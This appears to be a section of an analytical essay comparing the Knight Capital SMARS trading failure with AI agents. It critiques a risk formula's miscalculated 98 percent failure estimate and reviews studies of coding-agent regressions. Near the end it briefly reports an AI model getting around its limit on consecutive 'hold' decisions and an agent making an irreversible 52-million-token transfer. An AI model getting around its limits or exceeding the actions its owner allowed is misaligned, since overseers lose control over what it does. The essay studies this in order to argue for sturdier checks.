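Scharre's 2016 report offers a better parallel. After the Patriot missile system's first mistaken shootdown, crews kept their systems on standby. When one system gave a false alarm of an incoming missile, its operator brought it to "ready". The operator had forgotten or did not know that the system was in automatic mode, in which "ready" meant it would fire. It shot down a US Navy jet. Knight's staff made the same kind of mistake with the rollback, taking a sensible precaution without knowing that an earlier setting had changed its effect.

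Two works from late 2026 use Knight in discussing AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists it among failures of data quality and lineage, the record of where data came from. That fits the 33 Account, whose balance did not show where the shares had come from. But the work's distinction between access control and action control is more useful for the router. Access control decides what data a system may use, while action control decides, at the moment the system acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. SMARS was authorized to send orders to exchanges, but Knight had no check on whether it should send each one.

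Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, cite Knight in a study of AI agents that write code. A new feature can pass all its own tests and still fail because of something in the older code around it. The researchers had three AI models build a small program in ten steps, under five ways of organising the work, and ran hidden tests after each step. Only one of the 315 runs ended with a broken function that had worked earlier.

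This result is reassuring about ordinary development, but such a test would have missed Knight's fault. The study counts a broken function as a regression only if the program is still supposed to perform it. Knight had already retired Power Peg when it broke Power Peg's count, so the fault would not have qualified. Ten steps in a small program are also much simpler than nine years of changes to a trading system on eight servers.

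Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin describe less reassuring results from a test by Pan and colleagues that used sequences of three maintenance tasks on existing programs. Agents completed fewer of the later tasks when other agents had done the earlier work than when human developers had. The gap was 5.6 percentage points, or 14 points when success also required the earlier functions to keep working.

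### A failure probability of 98 percent

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to illustrate a formula for the risk of automated systems:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that a system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average cost when harm occurs. For Knight, they put the loss at $440 million, the level of automation at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million:

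$440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives P(F) = 0.98, from which they conclude that each deployment of software at Knight was almost certain to fail.

The conclusion does not follow, because the $440 million is what Knight lost once, not its expected loss. An expected loss is an average over all deployments, including those that go well. Suppose that 1 percent of deployments fail, that 90 percent of failures cause harm, and that harm costs $500 million on average. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $4.5 million per deployment. Out of 1,000 deployments, about nine would cost an average of $500 million each, and the rest would cost nothing. Anyone who treated a $440 million loss from one of those nine as the expected loss would also calculate a failure probability of 98 percent instead of 1 percent.

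If the 98 percent figure were right, about seven of every eight deployments at Knight would have cost the firm around half a billion dollars, and it could not have survived its first few.

The calculation has two other errors. It uses the level of automation as the probability of harm, although in the paper's automated lending example, an automation level of 0.9 goes with a probability of 0.85. It also uses an estimated maximum loss where the formula needs an average. The answer depends heavily on that estimate, as the following table shows.

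| Assumed cost when harm occurs | Calculated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| $450 million | 109 percent |
| $500 million | 98 percent |
| $1 billion | 49 percent |
| $6.65 billion, Knight's gross position | 7 percent |

The first row is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, yet it assumes a cost only a tenth lower than Srivastava and Sah's. Estimating the real failure rate would require knowing how many times Knight had installed comparable software and how many of those installations had failed. Neither number is public. Later in the paper, they write that measuring such rates requires counts of deployments and data from testing or monitoring. They present Knight as an illustration and leave testing their framework to future work.

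They also estimate that more testing would have cut the expected loss by 90 percent, to $45 million, and that more human oversight would have cut it by 83 percent, to $74 million. Both dollar figures depend on the mistaken calculation. The 83 percent figure doesn't, but it only restates their assumption that oversight would lower the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15.

The formula is sound under its assumptions, and it separates how often failures happen from how likely they are to cause harm, which people often confuse. Knight could have made failures rarer by reviewing installations, or made them less likely to cause harm by checking orders before sending them. A firm that only tries to make failures rarer is relying on never making a mistake.

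The framework assumes that severity doesn't depend on the level of automation, and this assumption fits Knight less well. In the square model, a rule that stopped SMARS after five minutes would have reduced the loss from $460 million to about $6 million. When a faulty system keeps trading until somebody stops it, faster intervention mainly reduces the size of the loss. Srivastava and Sah list the link between automation and severity as an open question and note that an AI agent's errors may similarly build up over many actions before anyone detects them.

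### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like today's AI agents, SMARS acted faster than people could diagnose a fault, could commit its owner's money without approval, and was not connected to the other systems whose records showed the error. These problems can arise whether a programmer wrote the rules or a machine learned them from data. The AI agent that gave away its 52 million tokens in February 2026 also had permission to make an irreversible transfer far larger than any its owner had planned.

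But SMARS, Knight's order router, had no goals, did not learn and could not exercise judgement. If a pre-trade check had blocked its orders, it would not have looked for another way to send them. An AI agent might look for a way around such a check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got around its limit on consecutive "hold" decisions. Limits for such agents therefore have to withstand attempts to get around them.

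Knight's programmers could have found the fault by reading the code or running Power Peg once with a small order. Learned systems are harder to inspect. Scharre describes image-recognition networks that classified ordinary pictures well but identified meaningless patterns as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Testers can't assume such a system will fail only where a person would.

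An AI agent might also have done better than SMARS in some ways. If it could read e-mail, it might have connected the 97 "Power Peg disabled" messages with the orders leaving SMARS. It might also have recognised that buying 50,000 shares for a customer who wanted 500 was absurd, and stopped without a specific rule. SMARS could do neither. Knight's accident provides no evidence about whether AI agents would do these things reliably, which would have to be tested in experiments on the agents themselves.
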